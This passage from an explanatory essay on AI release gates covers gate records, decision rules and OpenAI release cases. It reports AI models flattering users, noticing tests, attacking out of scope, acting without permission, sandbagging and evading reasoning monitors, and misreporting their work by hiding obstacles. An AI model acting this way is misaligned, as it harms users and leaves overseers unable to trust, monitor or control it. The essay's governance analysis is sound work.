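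The review's verdict on situational awareness is out of date in at least one respect. The review covers studies found up to August 2025, and OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.2 showed metagaming in most tests for scheming. Metagaming is only part of what the review means by situational awareness, but it is the part that can make a gate unreliable. A safety argument that relied on models being unable to notice tests would have needed rewriting within months.

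Better experiments could improve some of these ratings, but Uuk and colleagues doubt they could do so for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether a model can copy itself across the internet and evade removal would risk causing the harm. They recommend more realistic test environments and reporting of incidents after release, but warn that the worst incidents might be impossible to detect, to trace to a model or to recover from. An absence of reported incidents would then be very weak evidence of safety, since nobody would know how many trials it covered or whether a failure would have shown up.

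## Recording the tested question beside the release outcome

When nobody can observe the outcome, as with the rarest harms, reviewers can judge a release decision only by what the company knew and assumed at the time. For common faults, they can also compare what the company expected with what happened. Both require a record written before the release, called a gate record. It states the tested question, the release outcome, the assumptions that connect them and the evidence for each assumption.

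### The fields of a gate record

The hypothetical company could have written the record below for version A. This version failed on 15 of the 1,000 hard prompts and so passed the gate, but it would exceed the limit in use.

| Field | Entry for version A | Why the field is there |
|---|---|---|
| Release outcome | At most 10 unacceptable replies per 100,000, across all users' conversations, in the 30 days after release | Logs can later show whether the company achieved it |
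| Tested question | On what share of 1,000 hard prompts does the grader mark the reply unacceptable? Result: 1.5% | Readers can see how far the test is from the outcome |
| System tested | Version A, instructions version 14, all production filters on, no web search | Users may get a different system |
| Threshold and reason | 2%. This gives 10 per 100,000 if 0.5% of turns are hard and the candidate never fails on the rest | People can challenge a reason more easily than a bare number |
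| Prediction | Hard turns: 1.5 unacceptable replies per 100,000 turns of all kinds. Other turns: no forecast | Staff can compare it with the logs |
| Owner | Head of the chat product | One person must arrange the later check and answer for errors |
| Expiry date | 90 days after signing | Use can change without anyone noticing |
| Reopening events | Any change to the model, instructions, filters or tools; hard turns above 0.2% of a week's traffic; more than 10 unacceptable replies per 100,000 in any week | Some changes can't wait for the expiry date |

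The remaining fields list the assumptions, which are the five premises of the company's validity argument, and invented evidence for and against each one.

| Assumption | Evidence for | Evidence against, or missing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader applies the company's definition | Two reviewers, working blind, found 17 unacceptable replies where the grader found 15 | The grader missed two replies about medicines | Supported |
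| The result holds for other hard prompts | The candidate failed on 9 of 500 new ones (1.8%) | The true rate could still be above 2% | Partly supported |
| Failing on at most 2% of hard prompts means at most 10 unacceptable replies per 100,000 in use | Hard turns were 0.1% of last month's traffic | Nobody has tested the other 99.9% | **Unsupported** |
| Users will get the tested system | The settings of the tested and release versions match | Staff plan to add web search in week three | Supported until then |
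| Ten per 100,000 is tolerable | Most past failures were rude or unhelpful replies | There is no separate limit for severe failures | Partly supported |

The mismatch is in the third row. The release outcome covers every turn, but the company tested only the kind that makes up 0.1% of them. Those turns should produce about 1.5 of the 10 unacceptable replies that the limit allows. The company has no evidence that the other turns will produce 8.5 or fewer. The reason for the threshold also depends on the untested assumption that the candidate never fails on ordinary turns.

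Staff could now see that the missing test is a run on about 35,000 ordinary prompts. A run with no failures would support the remaining 8.5 per 100,000, but version A would probably fail on about seven prompts. The company would then forecast about 21.5 unacceptable replies per 100,000 and could hold the candidate back.

"Unsupported" doesn't mean false. Version B, which would have met the limit, would have had the same entry in that row.

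### Accurate figures collected for another purpose

Just before a launch, staff may want to fill the gap with a figure they already have. Suppose the support team logged 1,200 complaints about bad replies in the previous version's first 30 days, when the assistant sent 600 million replies. That is 0.2 complaints per 100,000 replies, far below the limit of 10 unacceptable replies per 100,000. Even if the count is accurate, the previous version met the limit only if users complained about at least 2% of unacceptable replies. If they complained about 1%, there were 120,000 such replies, or 20 per 100,000.

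*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this error in debates about self-driving cars. California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their mileage and disengagements, occasions when automated driving stops and a person takes over. People have used the reports to compare companies' safety. But the companies chose different routes, vehicles and conditions, so a company that tested on harder roads could report more disengagements with an equally good system. The state's motor vehicle department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies.

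Federal crash reports have other limits. Several may describe the same crash, and the counts aren't adjusted for how far each company's cars drove. Lin and colleagues identify five ways such data can fail to support a claim. The last column applies them to the complaint log.

| Mismatch | In driving data | In the complaint log |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | A disengagement is not a direct measure of safety | A complaint is not the same as an unacceptable reply |
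| Exposure | Crash counts leave out miles driven | Complaint counts leave out replies sent |
| Domain | Results from some roads may not hold on others | Complaints about the old version may not describe the new one |
| Capture | Companies differ in what they can learn about a crash | Many users never complain |
| Governance | The operator holds the data and may define the events | The product team decides which complaints count |

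Dividing by exposure solves only one of these problems. Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared Waymo's crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers. They regard it as stronger evidence than raw counts, but the comparison still depends on whether the human estimates come from similar roads and conditions. Waymo's involvement gave the researchers mileage data that public crash databases lack, but it is also a reason for others to repeat the study.

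Lin and colleagues' remedy is an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator states the claim and then the evidence it needs. This is a reason to fill in the release outcome before the tested question. They also warn that a company may never recover information it didn't log from the start. So before release, the chat-assistant company should confirm that it will be able to count the unacceptable replies and the total number of replies. Their argument draws on one industry, and they haven't tested whether such contracts prevent mistakes. The contract is meant for comparing systems, but its five questions also apply to a claim about a single system.

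### Missing evidence and a second calculation

A careful record doesn't help if the release report contradicts it. *Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI system that produced research packages, each containing a ledger of scores, a certificate and a report. In one package, the ledger supported 60 points and a failed certificate, but the report showed a 100-point "Gold Path". The package had passed every automated check. The function-level tests did not examine the finished release as a whole, and a separate consistency audit missed the contradiction.

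Liu proposes two rules that a release gate could adopt. The first is that missing evidence fails the release, whatever the other scores. If each mandatory check *gₖ* is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, *q* is the overall quality score and *θ* is its threshold, then

*accept only if every gₖ = 1 and q ≥ θ*

Under this rule, a high average can't make up for a missing item. In Liu's example, a package with no completed dossiers and four gaps received a 100-point tier.

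Under the second rule, a separate validator recomputes the decision from the underlying records and the written policy, and blocks the release if its result differs from the original program's. The validator may share general software, such as a file reader, with the original program, but not the code that computes the decision. The same people may write both, though Liu considers a validator written by another author or organisation stronger evidence.

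Suppose the summary for the chat-assistant gate reports a pass with 18 failures, or 1.9%. The validator reads the 1,000 rows and finds only 970 marks, because the grader timed out on 30 replies. Three failures among those 30 would bring the total to 21 and reverse the decision, so the gate should not return a pass until someone has marked all 30. The validator can detect the missing marks only if the log records "did not run" separately from "passed", as Xu recommends.

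Recomputing would not have stopped version A, because its 15 failures are below the 2% limit. The validator checks whether the documents are consistent with one another and with the policy, and they could all record the same wrong question. But if the policy also required evidence for every assumption, the release would automatically fail because of the unsupported row.

Such a strict rule would also wrongly block some good candidates, for instance when someone loses a log file. Liu would let staff collect the missing evidence or mark the claim as unknown, and would let an authorised person approve an exception for one exact version where the policy allows it. The rate of false blocks is unknown. Liu developed the proposal from three of his own systems, no outside organisation has replicated the results, and he has not yet compared the full method with simpler checks.

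### What existing formats capture

A company doesn't have to design the whole record itself, because four existing formats already cover parts of it.

| Format | What it captures | What it can leave out | Must it state the release outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | How someone built, ran and reported a test | Any field, since none is compulsory | No |
| STREAM | Details of chemical and biological tests | What will happen among users | No |
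| System cards | The safety tests a developer chooses to publish | Whatever the developer leaves out | No |
| Safety cases | A claim that a system is safe enough, with argument and evidence | A measurable rate and a period | In part |

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built the most detailed of these for describing a test. They extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice and organised them by stage, from design to publication. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists.

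An Evaluation Card is particularly useful for recording the tested question because it traces a score through up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to one scoring rule. In the paper's example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, as published by Artificial Analysis. A reader who saw only the quoted claim might take it for a result on all of MATH.

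Cards can also include a benchmark's goals, intended uses and known limitations. But the intended use of a benchmark isn't the outcome of a particular release. A chat assistant and a medical adviser could be tested on the same benchmark and need very different limits.

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM as a checklist for developers to follow and for outsiders to use in judging developers' reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets out 28 criteria in six categories, with model examples of good reporting. It addresses the problem that outsiders often can't tell from a published report whether a biological test was sound. But a developer can describe such a test fully without forecasting whether anyone will misuse the model, or how many people will.

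The STREAM standard is meant to improve system cards, also called model cards or model reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) describes them as public documentation of a developer's safety testing and compares three from spring 2025 with the standard. System cards are often the only account of a gate that outsiders see, but a developer can publish dozens of scores in one without stating which could have stopped the release.

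A safety case comes closest to a gate record because it has to begin with a claim about safety. Lin and colleagues note that a safety case is an argument that a single system is acceptable. In the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim specifies a harm and the kind of person who might cause it, which supplies an event and part of a population. The claim doesn't need to include a rate or a period. For example, "the model can't help an unskilled attacker" has no date by which anyone must check it. A company that already writes safety cases could produce most of a gate record by adding a prediction, an expiry date and reopening events.

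### What the EU and NIST ask for

Providers of general-purpose models can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Commission. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the drafting of the safety chapter in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). That chapter covers obligations on systemic risk, which the drafters expected to apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

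Appendix 3.2 of that chapter covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability during a test. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must reduce the chance that testers underestimate the model or that it deceives them. They must also match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model and the setting where the provider expects people to use it. Such methods include giving the model more computing time, better tools or additional training.

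In a gate record, those details belong under the system tested, and the likely misusers in the release outcome's population. The requirement makes a test more relevant to the outcome because testers have to consider who will use the model and how. But a provider could meet this requirement without stating how much harm it expects.

NIST, the US standards institute, has published its recent guidance as voluntary drafts, including NIST AI 800-2, which it announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, NIST asks evaluators to document how they intend to use the measurements and what property they are assessing, to report uncertainty,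 and to qualify their claims.

Documenting the intended use comes close to stating a release outcome, but an intended use such as "to inform the release decision" names no event, population or period. The draft also concentrates on what models can do, as a comment from Princeton University points out. The comment urges NIST to treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy, which matters for a chat assistant that usually answers well but occasionally answers badly.

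According to ExecutiveGov, a related NIST report, AI 800-3, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions it represents. NIST demonstrates its statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks. For the chat-assistant gate, the method would better estimate the failure rate on other hard prompts, but it wouldn't help estimate the rate on the 99.9% of turns that are not hard.

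NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is closer to a gate record because it has the organisation state its own objectives before choosing what to measure, running the tests and interpreting the results. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Corporate Compliance Insights comments that the aim should be to learn what the organisation needed to know about the system in its intended use, rather than to show that the system has "passed TEVV".

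Guidance is still developing for harms that a company can't count in its logs. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on 24 November for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI increases what people can do. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers automated tests, deliberately excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't address the link between score and outcome. A company could follow it closely and still have no support for the third row of version A's record.

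### When a record is only paperwork

A release team could object that it already has enough forms, and that staff under pressure will fill in another one with whatever lets them ship. Past experience supports this: Reuel and colleagues note that earlier documentation that required filling in new forms by hand was not widely adopted. When they applied their own format to 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had 10.7% of the information in the format, and none had a link to a plan registered in advance.

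Developers' reports omitted more of the settings needed to repeat a test than outsiders' reports did. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Developers may have kept better records than they published, but readers can't check them.

A record is falsifiable if someone can name in advance an observation that would show it to be wrong. Filling in every field would not answer the objection, because a complete record can still contain only statements that nothing could contradict.

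| Nothing could contradict it | An observation could contradict it |
|---|---|
| We expect the assistant to behave safely | From 1 to 30 March, a random sample of 1 million replies will contain between 40 and 90 unacceptable ones |
| The hard prompts represent difficult use | The candidate will fail on at most 3% of 500 hard prompts that staff write after training ends |
| We will monitor changes in use | The data team counts hard turns every Monday, and the record reopens if they exceed 0.2% of the week's traffic |

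The sample is large enough to test the first prediction. At the limit of 10 per 100,000, a million replies should contain about 100 unacceptable ones, and chance would rarely bring the number below 80. If reviewers found 60, the company would have good evidence that it had met the limit. If they found 130, both the prediction and the release outcome would have failed. A predicted range of 0 to 1,000 would be almost useless because it would include nearly any result.

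Staff also have to record the prediction before they see the logs and keep the original when they revise it. OpenAI's researchers did this when they registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and later published the versions side by side. Liu would enforce this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone edits the file, its hash changes. Someone other than the owner should make the comparison, since the owner has the most to lose from a failed prediction. The record should also state what happens if the prediction fails. For example, the extrapolation assumption would return to "unsupported", and no later candidate could rely on it without new evidence.

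A gate meant to prevent a harm such as a pandemic should not be tested by waiting for the harm to happen, but the assumptions behind it can still be falsifiable. A developer could predict that an outside team will not get past its safeguards in 200 hours of work, or that novices with the model will complete a safe laboratory task no more often than novices without it. If the outside team succeeds in 30 hours, the developer learns, before anyone has caused the harm, that its argument has failed.

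## Deciding on a release when the test and the outcome do not match

When a gate record shows a mismatch before the release, as version A's did, whoever decides on the release can hold the candidate, restrict who gets it or what it can do, release it in stages, collect better evidence, or override the gate and write down why. The best choice depends on how the gate and the other evidence disagree.

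| Situation | At the chat-assistant company | Default response |
|---|---|---|
| The gate passes, but other evidence is bad | The candidate fails on 1.5% of hard prompts, but two experienced testers say it agrees with everything they tell it | Hold until someone has measured the problem |
| The gate fails, but other evidence is good | Version B fails on 4% of hard prompts but does well with volunteers | Extend the trial, or override with written reasons |
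| The gate doesn't address the outcome | Every prompt is a single message, and the worry is about long conversations | Withhold the untested use and test it |
| The evidence is inconclusive | The grader marked 970 replies, found 19 failures and timed out on the other 30 | Finish the measurement before shipping |

### How sure the company has to be

Let *B* be the benefit of a good release and *L* the loss from a bad one, both compared with keeping the current version. Let *p* be the probability that the release outcome would be bad. The expected gain from releasing is

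*(1 − p) × B − p × L*

This is positive only if

*p < B / (B + L)*

If the possible loss equals the possible benefit, the company should release when *p*, the probability of the loss, is below 50%. If the loss is 20 times the benefit, *p* has to be below 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, *p* has to be below about 0.1%.

The gate's score affects this decision only by changing *p*, and a mismatch can change *p* without changing the score. Suppose 80% of candidates are good, and the gate passes 95% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. After a pass, *p* is 1.3% (one minus the precision of a pass), well below the limit of 4.8%. Then a reviewer points out that every prompt is a single message, while the harm the company fears comes from long conversations. If the gate's result is unrelated to that harm, *p* is still 20%, the same as before the test.

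The company now knows only that *p* is between 1.3% and 20%. If it is 75% confident that the gate tracks the outcome, its overall estimate of *p* is 6.0% (0.75 × 1.3% + 0.25 × 20%), and it should no longer release the candidate to everyone. It would have to be at least 82% confident in the gate to release the candidate to everyone.

At 6.0%, though, there are other options besides holding the candidate. The next table compares the responses when *L* is 20 times *B*, using invented figures for how well each works.

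| Response | Assumptions | Expected gain (multiples of *B*) |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | None | −0.26 |
| Hold indefinitely | None | 0 |
| Restrict features | Keeps 90% of the benefit and removes 80% of the loss | 0.61 |
| Release in stages | Stops 90% of bad versions after 5% of the loss; delay costs 5% of the benefit | 0.72 |
| Test first | Passes 95% of good versions and 10% of bad ones; costs 2% of *B* | 0.75 |

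Other figures would change the order of the last three options, and the company could also combine them. Staging works only if the company can stop the harm early. If the first few users could cause the whole loss, for example by stealing something irreplaceable, the gain from staging falls to −0.31, which is worse than the gain from releasing to everyone.

Under these assumptions, restricting features raises the acceptable *p* from 4.8% to about 18%, because it reduces the loss by a larger proportion than the benefit. A restriction that removes the popular features and leaves the dangerous one would lower it.

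The rule has weaknesses. Staff who want to ship will tend to overestimate *B*, and the people who gain from a release may not be the ones who suffer if it goes wrong. Nobody can measure *p* for a catastrophe precisely enough to compare it with a limit of 0.1% or less, but the company can still calculate the limit and ask what evidence could support a probability that low.

### Good scores and uneasy testers

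In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of why it released the update.

The update's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, though no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. It discussed whether to withhold the update on the testers' doubts alone and decided to launch because users had responded well, a decision it now calls wrong.

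The users' approval was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training, and it also used these ratings as one of the measures in its A/B tests. Because the model had been trained partly to win approval, its success in winning approval was little evidence that the replies were good for people. The A/B test largely repeated the training signal when OpenAI needed an independent check on it.

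OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that went well, so we can't conclude from this case alone that it should have trusted them. If they had doubts about every launch, those doubts would not help separate bad updates from good ones. The better argument for waiting is that staff could have investigated the doubts with little effort, by writing a few hundred prompts in which a user proposes something foolish and comparing how the old and new versions responded. A delay of a week or so would have done little harm compared with releasing the wrong model to a service that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million users a week.

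OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The rollback couldn't undo any conversations that had already encouraged someone to act on an impulse.

### A stop rule for a staged release

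A two-day rollout leaves almost no time to learn from the first users before everyone else gets the model. A staged release can limit harm only if the company decides in advance how long each stage lasts and which result will end it.

The chat-assistant company sends 20 million replies a day, so a release to 1% of users produces about 200,000. A version exactly at the limit of 10 unacceptable replies per 100,000 would produce 20 unacceptable replies a day, version B about 12 and version A about 43. Suppose the company stops the release if it finds more than 30 in a day. This rule would stop version A on the first day about 98% of the time, after roughly 43 unacceptable replies instead of the 4,300 a day it would produce at full scale. Version B would almost never trigger the rule. A version at the limit would trigger it on about 1% of days, or about 9% of the time over a week of daily checks.

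Those figures hold only if the company recognises the unacceptable replies it sees. If OpenAI had given the GPT-4o update to 1% of its users for a month and watched only their ratings, the ratings might have stayed high. A stage needs at least one measure that didn't influence training or the original gate, such as human review of a random sample of conversations.

### When the gate doesn't address the outcome

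No test covered sycophancy, the fault in the GPT-4o update. At the time, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. A model could pass all of these tests with almost any level of sycophancy.

Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix a mismatch between the test and the outcome. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-week experiment on a coding agent. The experiment might cover routine debugging, but after the release people also use the agent to migrate code between systems. If the experiment included a few migrations, analysts could give them more weight, under suitable assumptions. If it included none, no amount of debugging data would show how well the agent handles them.

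The release team should therefore not treat the score as a measure of the untested use, and should check whether it can block that use. The chat-assistant company could limit conversations to ten turns until it had tested longer ones. The coding agent's developer could block migrations. Restricting an unrelated feature, or releasing to fewer people without recording how they use the product, would reduce exposure, but the company would learn nothing more about the outcome.

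### When the evidence is inconclusive

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, forbids deploying a model with High capability until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. For a model with Critical capability, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if nobody plans to release it.

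OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model could reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In August, the evidence on whether Astra had reached this level was preliminary, but OpenAI tightened its controls in case it had. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

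Pausing was the right default for a test of a dangerous capability. If Astra turned out to be less capable than feared, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of work. If it was as capable as feared and OpenAI had carried on, a mistake could have damaged systems outside the company. *L* was much larger than *B*, so even a modest *p* justified the pause.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It attributes this to the suspected capability and to its agents' earlier attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity monitored.

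OpenAI then collected better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but the company suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. Instead of ignoring the score for that reason, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still ran code of its own choosing on the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two unreported flaws. In separate expert-led work, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the host machine. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

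### Releasing a model above the threshold

Once the capability was confirmed, OpenAI couldn't argue that Astra was unable to do serious harm. The company had to justify the release by its safeguards, and it needed separate evidence that they worked.

| Evidence from OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat refusals) | 59% | 91.5% | How attackers would adapt |
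| Went after surrounding systems in a simulated test like the Hugging Face incident | 56% of tests | None | Behaviour in other settings |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in simulated internal coding tasks | Baseline | About half as many | Work by outside customers |

A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but an attacker who keeps trying would probably get past the model's refusals. OpenAI has classifiers and account-level checks behind the refusals, so the release depended on how well all the safeguards worked together.

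The second row is even harder to interpret because OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Sol's figure as 48% in a test it describes in similar terms. Astra's figure is zero in both accounts. But UK AISI got the opposite ranking when it tested whether the models would stay within bounds. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some runs the model reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

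UK AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. The results therefore don't show how often Astra would go out of scope in real use. They do show that staying within scope in one test doesn't guarantee it in another. Astra left the surrounding systems alone when stuck on a hard exploit, but sometimes attacked a software supplier. A company with only the first result would have overestimated how widely it applied.

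OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow over the next few days. Only a small group of testers initially had access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities, with more defenders to follow. This put the strictest limit where the possible loss was greatest. OpenAI warned that its checks might also stop legitimate work, including some unrelated to security.

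OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a weakness in one of those safeguards, the monitors that read the model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour. In adversarial tests, Astra could deliberately underperform undetected and could sometimes evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, though OpenAI notes that testers mostly had to instruct it to do so.

This is the best documented of OpenAI's three decisions, and broadly a good example of restricting access under uncertainty. Its weakest point is the phrase "sufficiently minimised", for which OpenAI gives no probability, rate or limit. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much worse the evidence would have had to be to stop the release.

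### A release that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, later in September because it fell short on scope and authorisation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also faulted how the model told users about its work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) attributes both reasons to the company.

Most of the other details come from a *Wall Street Journal* article that other outlets repeated. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites it for the finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model also continued tasks without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls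 the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up early.

On this account, the gate failed a candidate that had improved in other ways, but those improvements weren't a reason to override the gate. An agent that persists through obstacles is more useful, but it is also more dangerous if it exceeds its authority. Persistence could therefore increase both *B* and *L*, and it doesn't show whether the model will stay in scope.

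The decision fits OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o rollback, to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch. None of these press accounts includes the tests, scores or threshold, so readers can't judge whether the gate predicted what users would have experienced. Later events can't show this either, because the public never used the model.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi) quotes the company's safety report, which describes both models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior in a section titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI had stopped GPT-6.1 partly over a similar fault.

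GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 in this respect and only slightly worse than GPT-6. Or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September. Deciding between these explanations would require GPT-6.1's scores.

Both new models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI changed the release candidates by adjusting when they refuse high-risk requests. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened its default cyber restrictions, and that it acknowledges the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. OpenAI is still investigating why the models leave obstacles out of their reports.

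### "This gate does not predict the outcome, so it should not block release"

A company needs enough other evidence to release a candidate that failed the gate, even if the candidate's team is right that the gate is invalid. The team would be right about version B, for example, which fails on hard prompts but would meet the limit in use.

In the earlier gate example, 20% of candidates are bad. If the gate works, a candidate that fails has an 83% chance of being bad. If the gate is worthless, the chance is 20%, which is still about four times the 4.8% limit. Showing that the gate is worthless therefore gives the team a reason to disregard the fail, but no evidence that the candidate is safe. The gate's passes would be uninformative too, so the company would also have to stop relying on them for earlier versions.

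People also tend to look for flaws only after a result they dislike. Suppose staff search for a flaw in the gate whenever a candidate fails, and ship the candidate if they find a convincing one, which happens 40% of the time for good and bad candidates alike. The share of bad candidates that get through then rises from 5% to 43%, and the chance that a cleared candidate is bad rises from 1.3% to about 10%. This would ruin the gate even if every flaw they found were real, because nobody looks equally hard at the passes.

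However, the team's argument deserves a reply on its merits, because wrongly blocking a good candidate does harm. If the current assistant gives 21.5 unacceptable replies per 100,000 and version B would give 6, each day of delay means about 3,100 more unacceptable replies. Keeping an old model is also a decision about safety, and staff can easily forget to count the old model's failures.

A bad gate can also take the place of a better one. Reviewers who spend 33 hours marking replies to hard prompts can't spend that time on ordinary conversations. Developers may train the next model to pass the test, and managers may feel reassured that somebody has checked. If the gate's separation is near zero, these are good reasons to retire it.

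So the team can argue that the gate should not be able to block future releases, but it has to support this release with other evidence. Suppose it runs version B in a trial that 90% of good versions and 2% of bad ones would pass, and the version passes. If the gate has no predictive value, the chance that version B is bad falls to about 0.6%, and the company should release it. If the gate works, the chance is still about 9.5%, and the company should not release it. The decision now depends on whether the gate works, which the team can check by running the gate on earlier versions with known outcomes.

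### Changing a gate after a result

A company could make it a rule that changes to a gate apply only to later candidates. Staff would then have no reason to loosen the test to get the current version through, and reviewers could trust that the threshold was set before the score was known.

But the rule goes too far when the flaw has helped a candidate pass. If staff find after a pass that the grader missed dangerous advice about medicines, they shouldn't ship that version just because the new grader doesn't apply until next month. A reasonable amendment is to immediately apply any change that makes the gate stricter and delay only those that make it looser.

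Correcting a mistake in how staff ran the test is different, because it doesn't change the gate. If someone left the production filters off, staff should rerun the test under the original rules. The company should check for such mistakes after passes as well as fails, for example by having someone inspect every run before they see the score.

A team could get around the amended rule by renaming version B, changing one line of its instructions and submitting it as a later candidate. To prevent this, the company can require evidence that a looser gate predicts the outcomes of earlier versions before anyone uses it for a decision. But if changes that tighten the gate take effect at once and changes that loosen it take effect slowly, then over the years the gate will become harder to pass, including for good candidates. A scheduled review that can also remove tests would limit this.

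When a release is urgent and the gate seems to have blocked it wrongly, overriding the gate is better than hurriedly changing it. After an override, the gate record still shows that the candidate failed, along with who released it anyway and what they expected to happen. If someone instead raises the threshold from 2% to 4%, the record shows a pass, and later readers may never learn that the decision was disputed.

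### Which measures should block a launch

Tests and outcomes conflict partly because organisations run many tests without deciding what each one is for. Chou, a data scientist at Netflix, wrote *From More to Better* with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other organisations after a roundtable on experiments. The paper proposes that every measure should have a clear role in decisions. A test of one debugging task can help developers fix a weakness without affecting the launch. Whether that weakness should block a launch depends on how often users will meet it and how serious the consequences are. A rare but damaging failure may justify stopping a release even when average quality has improved.

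Like Kane, they tie validation to the intended use. A model that screens early ideas only has to separate promising ones from poor ones, whereas one that supports a launch should reliably estimate the size of the benefits and harms. A measure that is good enough to guide engineers' investigations may therefore be too weak to justify blocking a release. The paper reports the judgement of experienced practitioners but gives no data on whether organisations that follow their advice make better decisions.

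For the chat assistant, the roles might look like this.

| Measure | Role | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on self-harm prompts, with a separate limit | Blocks | The harm is severe, and an average would hide it |
| Forecast of unacceptable replies in ordinary use | Blocks | It estimates the release outcome directly |
| Failures on the 1,000 hard prompts | Informs | It shows what to fix, but ranked versions A and B in the wrong order |
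| Users' thumbs-up ratings | Informs | People may like a reply that harms them |
| Written doubts from expert testers | Blocks until someone has investigated | Testers may notice a fault that nobody measures |

The last row follows from the GPT-4o case, after which OpenAI committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. Giving every uneasy tester an unlimited veto would stop too many releases, so a tester's doubt should trigger an investigation with a deadline. If the investigation finds nothing, the launch can go ahead, and staff can later record whether the tester was right.

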